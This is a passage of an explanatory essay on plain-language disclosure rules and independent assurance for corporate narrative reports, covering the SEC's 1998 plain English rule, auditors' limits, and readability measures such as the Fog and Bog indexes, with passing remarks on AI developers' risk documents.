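# Plain-language rules and outside assurance for narrative corporate reports, and what they suggest for AI safety documents

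## Why corporate narrative is hard to read and hard to check

Companies that raise money from the public must publish long documents about themselves. Besides figures, these contain narrative disclosure, the mostly non-numerical text that describes what the company does, which risks it faces, how its managers explain the year's results, and how it treats its workers and the environment. *Plain English Disclosure* (1997), a proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces complaints about this prose to a 1951 treatise by the law professor Louis Loss. It also cites a 1969 study that found offering documents were often too long or complex for the average investor.

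Lawmakers have responded to these complaints with plain-language mandates, which are legal duties to write a document, or named parts of it, so that its intended readers can understand it. Readers also have little independent evidence that most of the text is true. The usual remedy is assurance, in which an independent practitioner examines evidence and publishes a conclusion on whether the information meets stated criteria. The question here is whether a rule can secure both clarity and truth, and at what cost. This now matters to AI developers too, because some laws require them to publish documents about the risks of their models.

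### The documents, their authors and their readers

A prospectus offers securities, such as shares or bonds, to investors. It must describe the company's business, management and financial condition so that investors can decide whether to buy. Companies write it with lawyers, accountants, underwriters and investment bankers, and its readers range from pension funds to people investing their own savings.

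Most US public companies file an annual report with the SEC on a form called the 10-K. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the form includes a description of the business, a list of risk factors, the financial statements, and management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the results in their own words. Shareholders also receive an annual report, which is sometimes a glossier, less detailed publication and sometimes the 10-K itself.

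In Britain, companies put much of the narrative in a strategic report, which is part of the annual report. *Guidance on the Strategic Report* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), names shareholders as the main readers of the annual report, along with other investors, lenders and creditors. Customers, employees and members of the public may read it too, but the FRC advises companies to put information meant for them elsewhere if the law allows.

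Companies often also report in a sustainability report, which describes their effects on the environment and on people, and often what climate change could do to their business. Some publish it separately and others include it in the annual report. Its readership is the hardest to define, because a campaigner, a neighbour of a factory and a fund manager may all read it.

Several departments in a company share the drafting. Of the 103 UK preparers who answered the survey in the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026), 43% worked in finance and 17% in investor relations, with others in legal, sustainability and communications teams. Among the 70 respondents whose organisations already use or are piloting generative AI tools, 61% use them for first drafts, according to the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*. That is about 43 of the 103.

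### Why the text is hard to read

Corporate reports are hard to read partly because they are long. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed the 10-Ks of 10,452 companies and found that the median length grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of the growth. Reports from smaller British companies on London's AIM market average 45,000 words, according to the head of their trade body, interviewed for *Smaller listed firms have great concerns over audit* by ICAEW, the accountants' institute. Some large companies have started to shorten theirs. *Is it time to rein in your report?* (2026), an article by the writing agency Stratton Craig, cites research which found that 60 of the FTSE 100, the biggest companies on the London exchange, had cut their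 strategic reports, by an average of 17%.

Much of the text is also boilerplate, generic wording that tells a reader little about the particular company. Dyer and colleagues found that in the median 10-K, 29% of the words were in sentences containing phrases that were extremely common across companies, and 67% were in sentences containing phrases that the same company had used the year before. British reports are repetitive too. In *Lessons from the first Simplifying Annual Reporting Sandbox cohort*, the regulator FRC describes finding near-identical information in the chair's, the chief executive's and the finance chief's reports. Deloitte read the governance reports of 50 listed companies for *Corporate Reporting Insights 2026* (2026) and found that two-thirds of them described the job of one senior director by repeating the words of the UK's governance code.

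The SEC observed in 1997 that sentences on a standard prospectus cover were typically 60 to 100 words long. Lawyers defended legal language by arguing that it is precise and that strict liability under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it dangerous to write any other way. SEC staff reviewed the few reported cases in which courts had found such liability, and the use of legal language had not decided any of them. The agency did concede that many of its own rules had contributed to the legalistic tone.

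A less innocent explanation is that some managers would rather readers did not understand their reports. Dyer and colleagues found that companies reporting losses wrote vaguer and more complicated text than profitable ones. This is consistent with that motive, but losses may simply take more explaining.

### Clarity and truth

The FRC distinguishes two qualities that everyday talk about "good disclosure" combines, although a company can achieve either without the other. It calls information fair and balanced when it is free from error, complete and neutral, and understandable when it is clear and concise.

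In an invented example, inspectors have found cracks in two of a chemical plant's nine storage tanks. The company has repaired one and still uses the other, and a leak could close the plant for months. The company's managers could report this in any of the following ways.

| Version | Risk statement | Could a writing rule catch it? | Could an outside check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and true | "Inspectors found cracks in two of our nine storage tanks this year. We have repaired one. We still use the other, and a leak from it could close the plant for months." | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch |
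| Clear and false | "Inspectors found no cracks in any of our nine storage tanks this year. We know of nothing that could close the plant for months." | No | Yes, from the inspection records |
| Obscure and true | "Periodic integrity assessment having disclosed indications of a structural nature in two of nine containment assets, of which one has undergone remediation and one remains in service, loss of containment from the latter could occasion an interruption of operations of some months' duration." | Yes | Only if the criteria include clarity |
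| Obscure and false | "Periodic integrity assessment having disclosed no indications of a structural nature in any of nine containment assets, no circumstance subsists that could occasion an interruption of operations of some months' duration." | Yes, for its wording only | Yes, once the reviewer has worked out what it means |

A regulator with only a writing rule would send back both obscure statements and pass both clear ones. If the company rewrote the obscure, false statement to comply, the result would be the clear, false one. A reviewer with the inspection records would find both false statements but might not object to the obscure, true one, which few shareholders would finish reading.

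The remedies help each other to some extent. The SEC argued that ambiguities and omissions are easier to notice in plain English than in turgid prose, so people who review a draft for accuracy are more likely to correct them. In one of its before-and-after examples, the original text attributed a company's history of losses partly to unspecified "non-cash accounting charges". The rewrite gave the cause, which was that each year the company wrote off part of the goodwill (the price paid above the value of the assets acquired) from ten acquisitions. The drafter had to find this reason elsewhere in the prospectus rather than just replace long words with short ones, and readers can check it against the acquisitions.

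Omissions are hard to catch with either plain-language rules or outside assurance. A company can write "We repaired a cracked tank this year," which is clear and true, and leave out another tank that is still cracked. The FRC's completeness requirement covers this omission, but nothing in the sentence points to it, so a reviewer has to know what the company knows to find it.

The mining company Vale published sustainability reports containing clear claims that were allegedly false. Its Brumadinho dam in Brazil collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. In an April 2022 complaint, the SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international safety standards. Vale's sustainability reports had assured investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100 percent of its dams were certified stable. Both claims were clear enough to satisfy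 a plain-language mandate. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the charges (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

Outside auditors had also checked Vale's dams. According to allegations in an enforcement database at NYU, Vale used unreliable laboratory data, concealed material information from its dam safety auditors, and removed auditors who threatened its certificates. If these allegations are true, a reviewer who only compared the sentence about certification with the certificates on file might well have passed it. The value of outside review depends on the reviewer's access to evidence and freedom to report an unwelcome result.

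### What a financial audit covers

In a financial audit, an independent accountant gathers evidence about the financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under the accounting rules. The statements include the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement, statement of shareholders' equity, and explanatory notes. For large US companies, the accountant also reports on internal controls over financial reporting.

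An auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements. According to the FRC's guidance, it provides no assurance over a British company's strategic report, and company law does not require outside assurance of that report. In the United States, *AS 2710*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors to read the "other information" in an annual report, which is everything except the audited financial statements and the auditor's report. They must consider whether it conflicts with the accounts, but they do not have to corroborate it. The international standard is similar, and according to the summary in the IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015), it does not apply to prospectuses.

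Most of an annual report therefore lies outside the audit opinion. Dyer and colleagues found that the financial statements and their notes, which the opinion covers, made up 30% of the text of 10-Ks in both 1996 and 2013. The audited part also contains a good deal of prose, because the notes are mostly words. For Britain, FM magazine's *Advice for managing the length of annual reports* (2017) cites a Deloitte survey in which narrative rose from 43% to 61% of the average report over about twenty years.

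Auditors have reasons not to extend their opinion to the whole document. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who doubts a narrative statement may lack the expertise to assess it, may have no standard for judging its presentation, and may have a valid difference of opinion with the client. All three problems apply to the claim that a leak could close the plant for months. An accountant cannot judge cracked steel, accounting rules do not prescribe how to describe the danger, and two competent engineers might disagree about it.

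Statements about the future are even harder to check. Eight in ten FTSE 100 companies included a plan for reaching net-zero emissions in their latest reports, up from about two in ten in 2021, according to IR Society (2026), a body for investor relations staff. A reviewer can test the assumptions behind such a plan and ask whether the board has set money aside for it, but nobody can verify in advance that the company will carry it out.

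Unaudited text still has some protection. US law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the 10-K. SEC staff review filings and may comment where an explanation is deficient or unclear, although the agency does not vouch for their accuracy. British directors face a milder rule, which makes them compensate the company for losses caused by a false strategic report only if they misled readers deliberately or recklessly, or dishonestly concealed a material fact. These safeguards have not removed even the errors that are easiest to find. Conflicts between the financial statements and other sections of the same report remain a key reason for the FRC's letters to companies, according to its *Annual Review of Corporate Reporting*.

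### The three parties to assurance

The international auditing standards' *Glossary of Terms* (2009) defines an assurance engagement as one meant to raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the information. An audit is the most familiar kind, but practitioners can also provide assurance on a carbon figure, a safety claim or a whole sustainability report.

That definition involves three parties. The preparer, whom the standards call the responsible party, produces the information and answers for it. The practitioner decides what evidence to gather, gathers it and reports a conclusion. The users rely on that conclusion. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, work does not qualify as assurance under the international framework if the preparer is the only intended user. A consultant's private memo to the managers of the chemical plant would therefore not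 qualify, however thorough the inspection.

An assurance practitioner must demonstrate independence, whether hired by the preparer or the users. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship* describes how easily a practitioner can lose it. A practitioner who reviews a company's draft before the formal engagement may challenge and criticise it, but one who helps write it would later be checking his or her own work. Keeping the same senior staff on an engagement for a long time also threatens independence, because they can become too familiar with the company. These cautions apply to any scheme that aims to make reports both clearer and independently checked, because the outsider best placed to improve an unclear paragraph may later have to judge whether it is true.

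The practitioner also has to know who the users are. ICAEW warns that without a reasonably definable group of users, such as investors, it may be impossible to decide whether the criteria are suitable. In the tank example, a statement could tell shareholders everything they want to know about the cost of a closure but omit what would leak, which is what a family living next to the plant needs to know.

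Plain writing also depends on deciding who the readers are. In 1997 the SEC told companies to identify their investors first, and to write for the less experienced ones if the audience was mixed. If a rule doesn't say who a report is for, the writer can't judge whether it is clear enough, and the assurance practitioner can't judge whether it is complete.

### What such a rule might cost

There was little evidence on the cost of plain writing when the SEC made its proposal. The first two companies in its pilot programme, Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, rewrote the cover page and summary of a joint merger document, and their lawyers reported that this had not increased their costs. This evidence covers only one transaction and relies on the lawyers' own account. Outside checking requires paid hours, access to internal records and people who understand the subject, and smaller listed companies in Britain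 already complain about the demands of their current audits.

Laws that require companies to disclose more can produce the hard-to-read prose that plain-language rules are meant to prevent. Dyer and colleagues found that companies for which new disclosure requirements were less relevant often complied with text that was especially repetitive, complex and full of boilerplate.

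## What the SEC's 1998 plain English rule required

The SEC had asked for clearer prospectuses several times before it told companies how to write them. In 1966 it encouraged companies to avoid complex legal language in prospectuses for employee benefit plans. Most of these prospectuses repeated or closely followed the plan's legal document. In 1982 it adopted Rule 421, which required every prospectus to be clear, concise and understandable. It issued more advice in 1991, after Congress complained about the documents companies used to combine limited partnerships, but its staff kept finding documents that did not explain these deals clearly. In January 1998 the SEC concluded that such measures had not produced widespread improvement, and it adopted a plain English rule that took effect on October 1.

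Rule 421(d), the plain English rule, set detailed requirements for a prospectus's front and back cover pages, summary and risk factors. An amended Rule 421(b) set looser requirements for the whole prospectus.

### Six principles for the front of the prospectus

Under Rule 421(d), a company had to organise, write and design these sections according to plain English principles. The drafters had to comply "substantially" with at least six of them:

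- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet lists for complex material, where possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
- no multiple negatives

The rule set no maximum sentence length, although the SEC had suggested 25 to 30 words in its 1997 proposal. The word "substantially" in the rule allowed for lapses, and the SEC accepted that a document can be clear despite an occasional long sentence or passive verb.

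The SEC limited the front cover to one page and let companies use pictures and charts as long as they were not misleading. The standard warnings on the cover still had to be prominent, but the agency advised against printing them in all capitals because it thought this made them harder to read.

Some commenters on the proposal objected that the SEC was dictating how to write. The SEC agreed that it was, but said that documents in its pilot programme had improved markedly when companies followed these principles. It also considered a performance standard for small companies, which would have set the result and let them choose the method, but decided that this would dilute the benefits to investors. A rule about features of the writing is easier to apply than a performance standard because anyone can point to a passive verb, but a writer can follow the rule and still confuse the reader.

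### A sentence from the Handbook

The SEC published *A Plain English Handbook* (1998) to help drafters, but it had no legal force. In the preface, the investor Warren Buffett recommends writing for a specific person. He writes his company's annual report as if to his sisters, who are intelligent but not experts in accounting or finance.

One example concerns a proxy, a shareholder's authorisation for someone else to vote their shares at a meeting. The original sentence told shareholders they could cancel their proxy.

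| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "The proxies solicited hereby for the Heartland Meeting may be revoked" | "You may revoke your proxy and reclaim your right to vote" | The reader learns who can revoke the proxy, and what happens if they do. |
| "subject to the procedures described herein" | "by following the directions on page 10" | The reader learns where to find the procedure. |
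| "at any time up to and including the date of the Heartland Meeting" | "up to and including the day of the meeting" | The drafter drops a defined term that the reader does not need. |

The rewrite has 27 words and the original has 30, which was already within the length the SEC suggested. The original would therefore have satisfied a rule about sentence length alone. Most of the improvement comes from information that the drafter added. The Handbook similarly says that translating existing text is not enough and that the key is to add something useful. The SEC had also rewritten this sentence in its 1997 proposal, but that version lacked the words about reclaiming the right to vote.

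The SEC presented all this as guidance and allowed for exceptions. It recommended using the passive voice sparingly rather than banning it, and warned that readability formulas cannot measure how clearly a writer has conveyed the information. It also encouraged companies to write their own versions of its examples, to avoid creating new boilerplate.

### Risks that belong to the company

A related provision, Item 503(c) of Regulation S-K (the SEC's main list of disclosure requirements), barred companies from presenting risk factors that could apply to any issuer or offering. Companies had to explain how each risk affected them or the securities on sale, and put it under a heading that described it. The chemical company with the cracked tanks, for example, could not have written only that industrial equipment may fail.

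The SEC's *Updated Staff Legal Bulletin No. 7* (1999) says that Item 503(c) appears to be the least understood of the plain English requirements and gives examples of how to meet it. In one, a lawn care company had used 50 words to say that its industry was highly competitive and that many competitors had more money. The staff's version, which has more than 300 words, states that the company is a third of the size of its next largest national competitor and describes how the largest competitor advertised and cut prices when it expanded five years earlier. It adds that the company expects about 17% of its long-term growth to come from smaller Midwestern markets, and that local rivals are better placed in nearly half of those markets.

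Nobody could produce the second version by editing the first, because the first doesn't contain the necessary facts. The SEC had maintained that its plain English requirements did not affect the substance of what companies must disclose or require additional information. That seems right for the wording rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the staff's own example of a risk factor, in which the company reveals a growth forecast and why it may miss that forecast.

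The staff also told companies that the goal was "clarity, not brevity", and that plain English could make some sections longer. But they expected most prospectuses to become shorter overall, because drafters would remove repetition.

### Looser duties for the rest of the document

Rule 421(b) covered the entire prospectus. It called for clear and concise sections, with short sentences and bullet lists where possible, and for descriptive headings. Drafters had to avoid legal and highly technical terms and could not rely mainly on glossaries or defined terms to explain things. A note to the rule listed four further habits to avoid:

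- legalistic or overly complex presentation
- vague boilerplate
- complex passages copied from legal documents without an explanation
- repetition that adds length but no information

Outside the front sections, the rule did not require the active voice or forbid multiple negatives. Much of it repeated advice the SEC had issued in 1991.

Technology companies complained that they needed technical terms to distinguish their products from competitors' products. The SEC accepted that some terms were unavoidable, but asked companies to explain them at first use and to avoid jargon that only a competitor or a specialist would understand. SEC staff later illustrated this with two descriptions of what Computational Systems, Inc. sold. The company's 10-K described "an integrated family of advanced predictive maintenance products", while a merger document from the pilot programme described instruments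 that help companies work out when their machines need repair.

Other commenters pointed out that institutional investors want to read the exact terms of a loan agreement or a bond. The SEC answered that companies already had to file their material contracts, so the prospectus could summarise the terms for everyone else. If the drafters could not summarise a clause adequately, they could quote it, as long as they explained what it meant to investors.

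The rules applied only to prospectuses, so a company could leave its 10-K unchanged. Some companies may incorporate their 10-K into a prospectus by reference instead of repeating its contents, and the staff decided that a 10-K incorporated as a whole did not have to comply either. But if a company used the risk factors in its 10-K to meet the prospectus requirement, those risk factors had to be in plain English.

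### The limits that the SEC dropped

After reading the comments, the SEC decided not to limit the length of the summary, limit the number of risk factors, or make companies rank their risks. It cited the comment letters and its belief that disclosure should focus on clear communication. It also said the change would reduce short-term costs for small companies.

These limits addressed problems the SEC had observed in 1997, when so-called summaries often ran to between 10 and 30 pages and disclosure documents typically failed to prioritise information. The final rules required a summary to be brief and risk factors to be concise and logically organised, but the only firm limit on length was the one-page cover. A company could therefore follow the six principles while listing sixty risks in short, active sentences and putting the cracked storage tank at number forty-three, where many readers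 would never reach it.

### Enforcement through comments and timing

The SEC enforced the rule through its existing review of registration statements, the filings that contain the prospectus, rather than through a new penalty. A company cannot sell the securities until its registration statement takes effect, and it usually asks the SEC to accelerate that date. Under the amended Rule 461, staff reviewing such a request had to consider whether the company had made a "bona fide effort" to follow the plain English rule. If it had not, they could ask the Commission to refuse the request.

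This gave the staff some power over a company that wanted to raise money quickly. Commenters feared frequent delays, but the SEC called these concerns unfounded, saying companies would have the usual opportunity to resolve staff comments in time for their financing. The test was also lenient, because it measured the company's effort rather than whether investors could understand the result.

In practice, the SEC pressed companies to comply mostly through comment letters. The official who reviewed a filing for legal compliance also reviewed its clarity, and put any plain English comments in the same letter. The staff did not review every filing, but they could pick one for a spot check, called a "monitor", of its plain English alone. The number of monitors depended partly on the staff's workload.

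Some commenters doubted that correcting grammar was a good use of the staff's time, and said that earlier staff comments had caused much of the repetition in prospectuses. The SEC promised to focus on whether material information was clear and to ignore grammatical mistakes. Yet the comments that staff reported issuing most often in the first months included detailed instructions on wording, such as telling companies to use their own names instead of "the Company", to stop capitalising "common stock", and to replace the word "such". Other comments addressed more serious obstacles, such as lists buried in long paragraphs, or terms invented for one prospectus that forced investors to learn a new vocabulary.

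### The liability objection

The American Bar Association and the Securities Industry Association were among those who wanted the SEC to encourage plain English without requiring it. They worried mainly that a company simplifying its language might leave out something material, and that investors might then sue over the omission. They asked for a safe harbor, a provision that would protect companies from liability for the sections they had to write in plain English.

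The SEC refused, replying that the rules concerned wording and format and that using plain English did not mean omitting important information. It also told companies not to add their own language to try to create a safe harbor.

Some people who wrote to the SEC questioned whether anyone could summarise complex matters in plain English. The SEC conceded that a summary cannot disclose everything, and said that courts should look at the whole document when deciding whether a company had made full disclosure. It also said that an omission from the summary should not automatically trigger the "buried facts" doctrine. Under that doctrine, a court can treat a disclosure as misleading if the company has obscured the significance of material information by burying it in, say, a footnote or an appendix.

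The reply is convincing for rewriting a single sentence. The simpler version in the proxy example omits nothing shareholders need, and SEC staff had already found that none of the reported section 11 cases depended on legal language. The reply is less convincing for a summary, because the drafter has to decide what to leave out and the SEC could only predict what courts would do. Dropping the three limits probably eased this problem, since a nervous company could still list every risk it had thought of.

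Some in the industry did not share the lawyers' fears. The Investment Company Institute (1997), which represents mutual funds, strongly supported better communication with investors. The SEC cited its letter for the view that plain English should reduce liability, because investors would be less likely to misunderstand the prospectus. Companies in the pilot programme generally expected no such reduction. Their consensus was that investors sue over whether a disclosure is material, and that its length and wording matter little. If they were right, both the lawyers' fears and the SEC's 1997 prediction that liability would in all likelihood decrease were exaggerated.

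### The pilot and its evidence on cost

The SEC began its pilot programme in 1996 and offered participants advice and faster reviews. More than 75 companies volunteered. To estimate costs and benefits, the SEC picked nine of them at random and asked about their experience, and six answered.

All six had spent longer on drafting. Four put the increase at 10%, and a company preparing its first public offering put it at 15%. The sixth company estimated 75%, while its lawyers estimated 200%. The six answers average about 22% with that company's own figure and about 43% with its lawyers' figure. The SEC also drew on an informal survey by the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, and estimated that legal and technical writing costs would rise by about 15%.

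Legal and technical writing took up about 48% of the hours needed for a registration statement, so the SEC estimated that a 15% increase in writing would add about 7% to the total, an average of 60 hours per filing. At $120 an hour, the added cost was about $7,200 per filing, or roughly $54 million in the first year, based on the 7,531 filings companies made in 1997. The hourly rate may be too low, because nearly all of the extra work was legal and technical writing, and the SEC assumed in the same analysis that lawyers cost $150 an hour and accountants $75. At the lawyers' rate, the added cost would be $9,000 per filing, although companies that used their own lawyers would have paid less.

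The SEC expected this extra cost to disappear after the first year, as companies gained experience. Four of the six respondents thought plain English would eventually take them less time than conventional drafting.

The six companies' documents became 11% shorter on average. One company cut its document by 35%, another found no appreciable difference, and a third estimated that its document had grown by 1%. The company that cut 35% was also the one that had spent 75% more time. Without it, the average reduction is about 6%. The SEC assumed that shorter documents would save 5% of printing costs, or $3,160 per filing. On these figures, a company that filed once a year would have recovered its first-year cost during the third year. Printing savings matter less for a document that investors read online.

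Other evidence on cost was mixed:

- A bond industry association predicted that costs could rise by up to 50%.
- Twelve companies that had already prepared a plain English document expected no material change in their annual burden.
- Of the nine comment letters that discussed costs and benefits, six expected costs to be low and temporary, while three thought they would be more significant.

The pilot companies had all volunteered, so they were probably keener on plain English than most, and none qualified as a small business. The SEC argued that they instead had a harder task than later companies would, because they had no models to copy. Both may be true. The evidence on benefits was even weaker. Two companies reported spending 12% and 20% less time on investors' questions, and all six agreed that investors benefit from clearer disclosure. But these were the companies' impressions, and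 the SEC reported no test of whether investors understood the new documents better.

### Extensions since 1998 and the proposals of 2026

In 2005, as part of a wider reform of securities offerings, the SEC extended the plain English requirement to periodic reports. It required most companies to include risk factors in their 10-Ks and to write them according to Rule 421(d). In 2006 it applied similar principles to disclosures about executive pay.

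Since 2020, the SEC has required companies whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages to include a bulleted or numbered summary of no more than two pages. This restores something like the limit that the agency abandoned in 1998, but companies can still list as many risks as they like in the full section. The current rule also discourages generic risks but doesn't forbid them, and companies that include them must put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors".

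Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and the director of its corporation finance division described risk factors as excessively long and defensive. They suggested a standard set of baseline risks, or some protection from liability. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports Atkins's argument that companies list nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against lawsuits brought with hindsight, and could otherwise concentrate on the risks distinctive to them. Liability protection resembles the safe harbor that the SEC refused in 1998, but the reasoning has changed. Lawyers in 1997 feared that simpler writing would leave something out, while Atkins thinks that fear of litigation makes companies include too much.

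The SEC's other plans for 2026 deal mainly with how much companies must disclose. In January it said it would reform Regulation S-K to avoid compelling "an avalanche of immaterial information", in the words of Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). In May it proposed matching disclosure duties more closely to a company's size and maturity, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026). In 1998, by contrast, it declined to give small companies a lighter version of the plain English rule.

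In November the SEC proposed reducing the number of tables on executive pay and focusing on the two most senior officers. The proposal is not final, so companies must still follow the existing requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, reported that another proposal, from September, would abolish the "glossy" annual report to shareholders. The SEC argues that the 10-K already contains the financial information. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that the annual reports are easier to find and usually easier to read. The SEC took a similar view in 1982, when it encouraged companies to give investors the glossy report rather than the more legalistic 10-K.

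## How to measure whether a document is readable

SEC staff judged compliance with the plain English rule by reading filings, which took time and let companies dispute the judgments. A regulator can also score a document with a formula, or give it to its intended readers and ask them factual questions. Formulas take little effort to run on thousands of filings, but they measure only the wording.

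### The Fog index

The formula that accounting researchers use most is the Fog index, which dates from 1952. It estimates how many years of schooling someone needs to understand a text on first reading. A score of 16 therefore corresponds to a college degree, as *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021) explains. Efretuei and Hussainey (2023), in *The Fog index in accounting research*, give the formula as:

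Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word is one with three or more syllables. The table applies the formula to the chemical company's two true statements about its cracked tanks.

| | Obscure statement | Clear statement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Periodic integrity assessment having disclosed indications of a structural nature in two of nine containment assets, of which one has undergone remediation and one remains in service, loss of containment from the latter could occasion an interruption of operations of some months' duration." | "Inspectors found cracks in two of our nine storage tanks this year. We have repaired one. We still use the other, and a leak from it could close the plant for months." |
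| Words | 43 | 32 |
| Sentences | 1 | 3 |
| Words per sentence | 43 | 10.7 |
| Complex words | 13 (30.2%) | 1 (3.1%) |
| Fog | 0.4 × (43 + 30.2) = 29.3 | 0.4 × (10.7 + 3.1) = 5.5 |

The 29 years of schooling isn't a literal requirement, but the formula ranks the two statements correctly. Shorter sentences account for about 13 points of the 24-point difference between their scores. A drafter could therefore have achieved much of the improvement in score by breaking up the long sentence, even while keeping the terms "containment assets" and "remediation".

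### Long words that investors already know

The SEC once considered using the Fog index to find badly written filings. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) argues that the index works poorly on business documents, mainly because it counts complex words. The most common complex words in annual reports include "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "operating", which investors already understand. The paper describes sentence length as a reasonable measure, but one that is hard to calculate for a 10-K. One program that researchers had used systematically understated the Fog index of 10-Ks.

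A typical 10-K scores about 19 on the index, which implies that its readers need more schooling than an MBA provides. Loughran and McDonald (2020), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, describe how Kim, Wang and Zhang tried to correct the index. They listed 2,028 long words that investors would know, such as "acquisition" and "auditor", and counted each as two syllables. The average score fell from 19.69 to 12.96. Sentence length had not changed, so the whole drop came from the listed words, which must make up about 17% of an average report's text.

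Switching to another traditional formula makes little difference. Loughran and McDonald compared several on 165,079 annual reports filed between 1997 and 2019. The correlation between the Fog index and the Flesch-Kincaid index, which counts syllables per word instead of complex words, was 0.96. Some researchers average six such formulas into one score, but formulas this similar share the same faults.

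### File size

Loughran and McDonald proposed a much simpler measure, the size of the complete text file that a company submits to EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Anyone can look this up without having to decide where sentences end. Loughran and McDonald defined readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value, so they tested the measure against what happened in the market. After controlling for other factors, they found that companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, bigger earnings surprises, and more disagreement among analysts about their earnings.

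In "Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures" (2014), Loughran and McDonald concluded that the SEC should worry less about style, which they thought hardly varied between 10-Ks, and encourage companies to write more concisely. They did not recommend a simple page limit, and they did not expect file size to work well as a measure of readability for other documents, such as press releases.

Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, replied that most of the variation in 10-K file size over time comes not from the text but from embedded PDFs and from HTML and XML, the code that formats a document or labels its data. Loughran and McDonald answered that they chose total size because it is easier to measure, and that it correlates very highly with the size after extraneous material is removed. But their own later figures give the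 criticism some support. The correlation between file size and word count, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.68, so differences in word count explain less than half of the variation in file size.

The critics' objection to file size is decisive for a regulator judging compliance. The SEC's rule encouraged tables and allowed charts, and both can make a file larger. A company could also improve its score by removing a photograph.

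The market evidence has a further weakness, because Siano and Wysocki found that the prevalence of numbers in a disclosure largely explains the links earlier studies reported between readability measures and economic outcomes. A report full of numbers may come from a company with more to explain. Efretuei and Hussainey, who reviewed 126 articles, similarly say the main challenge in using the Fog index is distinguishing a complicated business from obscure writing.

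Bushee, Gow and Taylor tried to separate obfuscation from the complexity a subject requires, using the conference calls where managers discuss results with analysts. They assumed that both sides need complicated language for a complicated subject, so they used the Fog index of the analysts' questions to predict that of the managers' remarks. They treated any complexity in the managers' language beyond that prediction as obfuscation. Annual reports contain no analysts' questions, so a regulator would need another benchmark, such as reports by similar companies.

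By 2020, Loughran and McDonald thought researchers should measure the complexity of the company instead of trying to measure readability. That may suit someone predicting share prices, but a regulator enforcing a writing rule needs to know what the drafter could have done better.

### The Bog index and counts of breaches

Bonsall and colleagues proposed the Bog index, which comes from StyleWriter, a commercial program for editing prose. *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text*, a 2024 review, gives its structure as:

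Bog = Sentence Bog + Word Bog − Pep

*The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text* (2024) explains that Sentence Bog measures sentence complexity and Word Bog measures word difficulty. Pep gives credit for engaging features such as names, conversational language and varied sentences. A higher overall score means harder text. The program also accounts for passive verbs, jargon and hidden verbs, which are actions turned into nouns, such as "interruption" for "interrupt".

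StyleWriter rates the difficulty of each word using a list of more than 200,000 words, from 0 for familiar words to 4 for abstract ones, rather than by counting syllables. This avoids the main objection to the Fog index, which counts "company" and "financial" as difficult just because they are long.

Bonsall and colleagues validated the index with controlled experiments and with the change in prospectuses that the SEC required in 1998. An experimenter can vary the wording of a passage and keep the facts the same, which researchers cannot do with real filings. The prospectuses add evidence from companies under a real legal duty. Together, these are better support for a measure of writing than a correlation with share prices, but they do not establish a score above which a document becomes unacceptable. The software is also proprietary, so a company that failed might find it hard to work out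 why.

A more transparent alternative is a composite score that counts breaches of the SEC's own principles. An analyst could count sentences of more than 30 words, passive verbs, multiple negatives and words on a published list of legal jargon. The analyst would adjust each count for the document's length, compare it with the average for all filings, and add up the differences. The company could then see which sentences had hurt its score.

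But some principles are easier to count than others. The obscure statement about the tanks has no passive verbs or multiple negatives, so a composite measure would count only one overlong sentence and any jargon on its list. The statement is obscure mainly because the drafter turned actions into nouns, as in "undergone remediation". The Bog index accounts for this, but the SEC's six principles do not mention it. Companies could also learn to avoid the listed words. Loughran and McDonald warn that managers would do the same if researchers judged the tone of reports from a short list of negative words.

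### A better score for a false sentence

Suppose the chemical company's draft contains this sentence:

"All our storage tanks are safe to use except one, which inspectors found cracked and which has not been repaired."

It has 20 words, one of them complex, so its Fog index is 0.4 × (20 + 5) = 10. An editor who wants a better score deletes everything after "use":

"All our storage tanks are safe to use."

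The sentence is now false and omits the fact that shareholders most need, but it scores as more readable. Its Fog index falls to 0.4 × (8 + 0) = 3.2, the file is smaller, and a composite score improves because the passive verb is gone. The Bog index would probably improve too, since the sentence is shorter and simpler.

More sophisticated software might not solve this problem. *In Search of Meaning* (2019), a review of computer analysis of financial text, notes that such methods are likely to perform poorly at detecting what a company has left out. A regulator that rewards low scores therefore gives companies a reason to cut qualifications, which are often the longest and most awkward parts of a sentence.

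### Asking readers what they think

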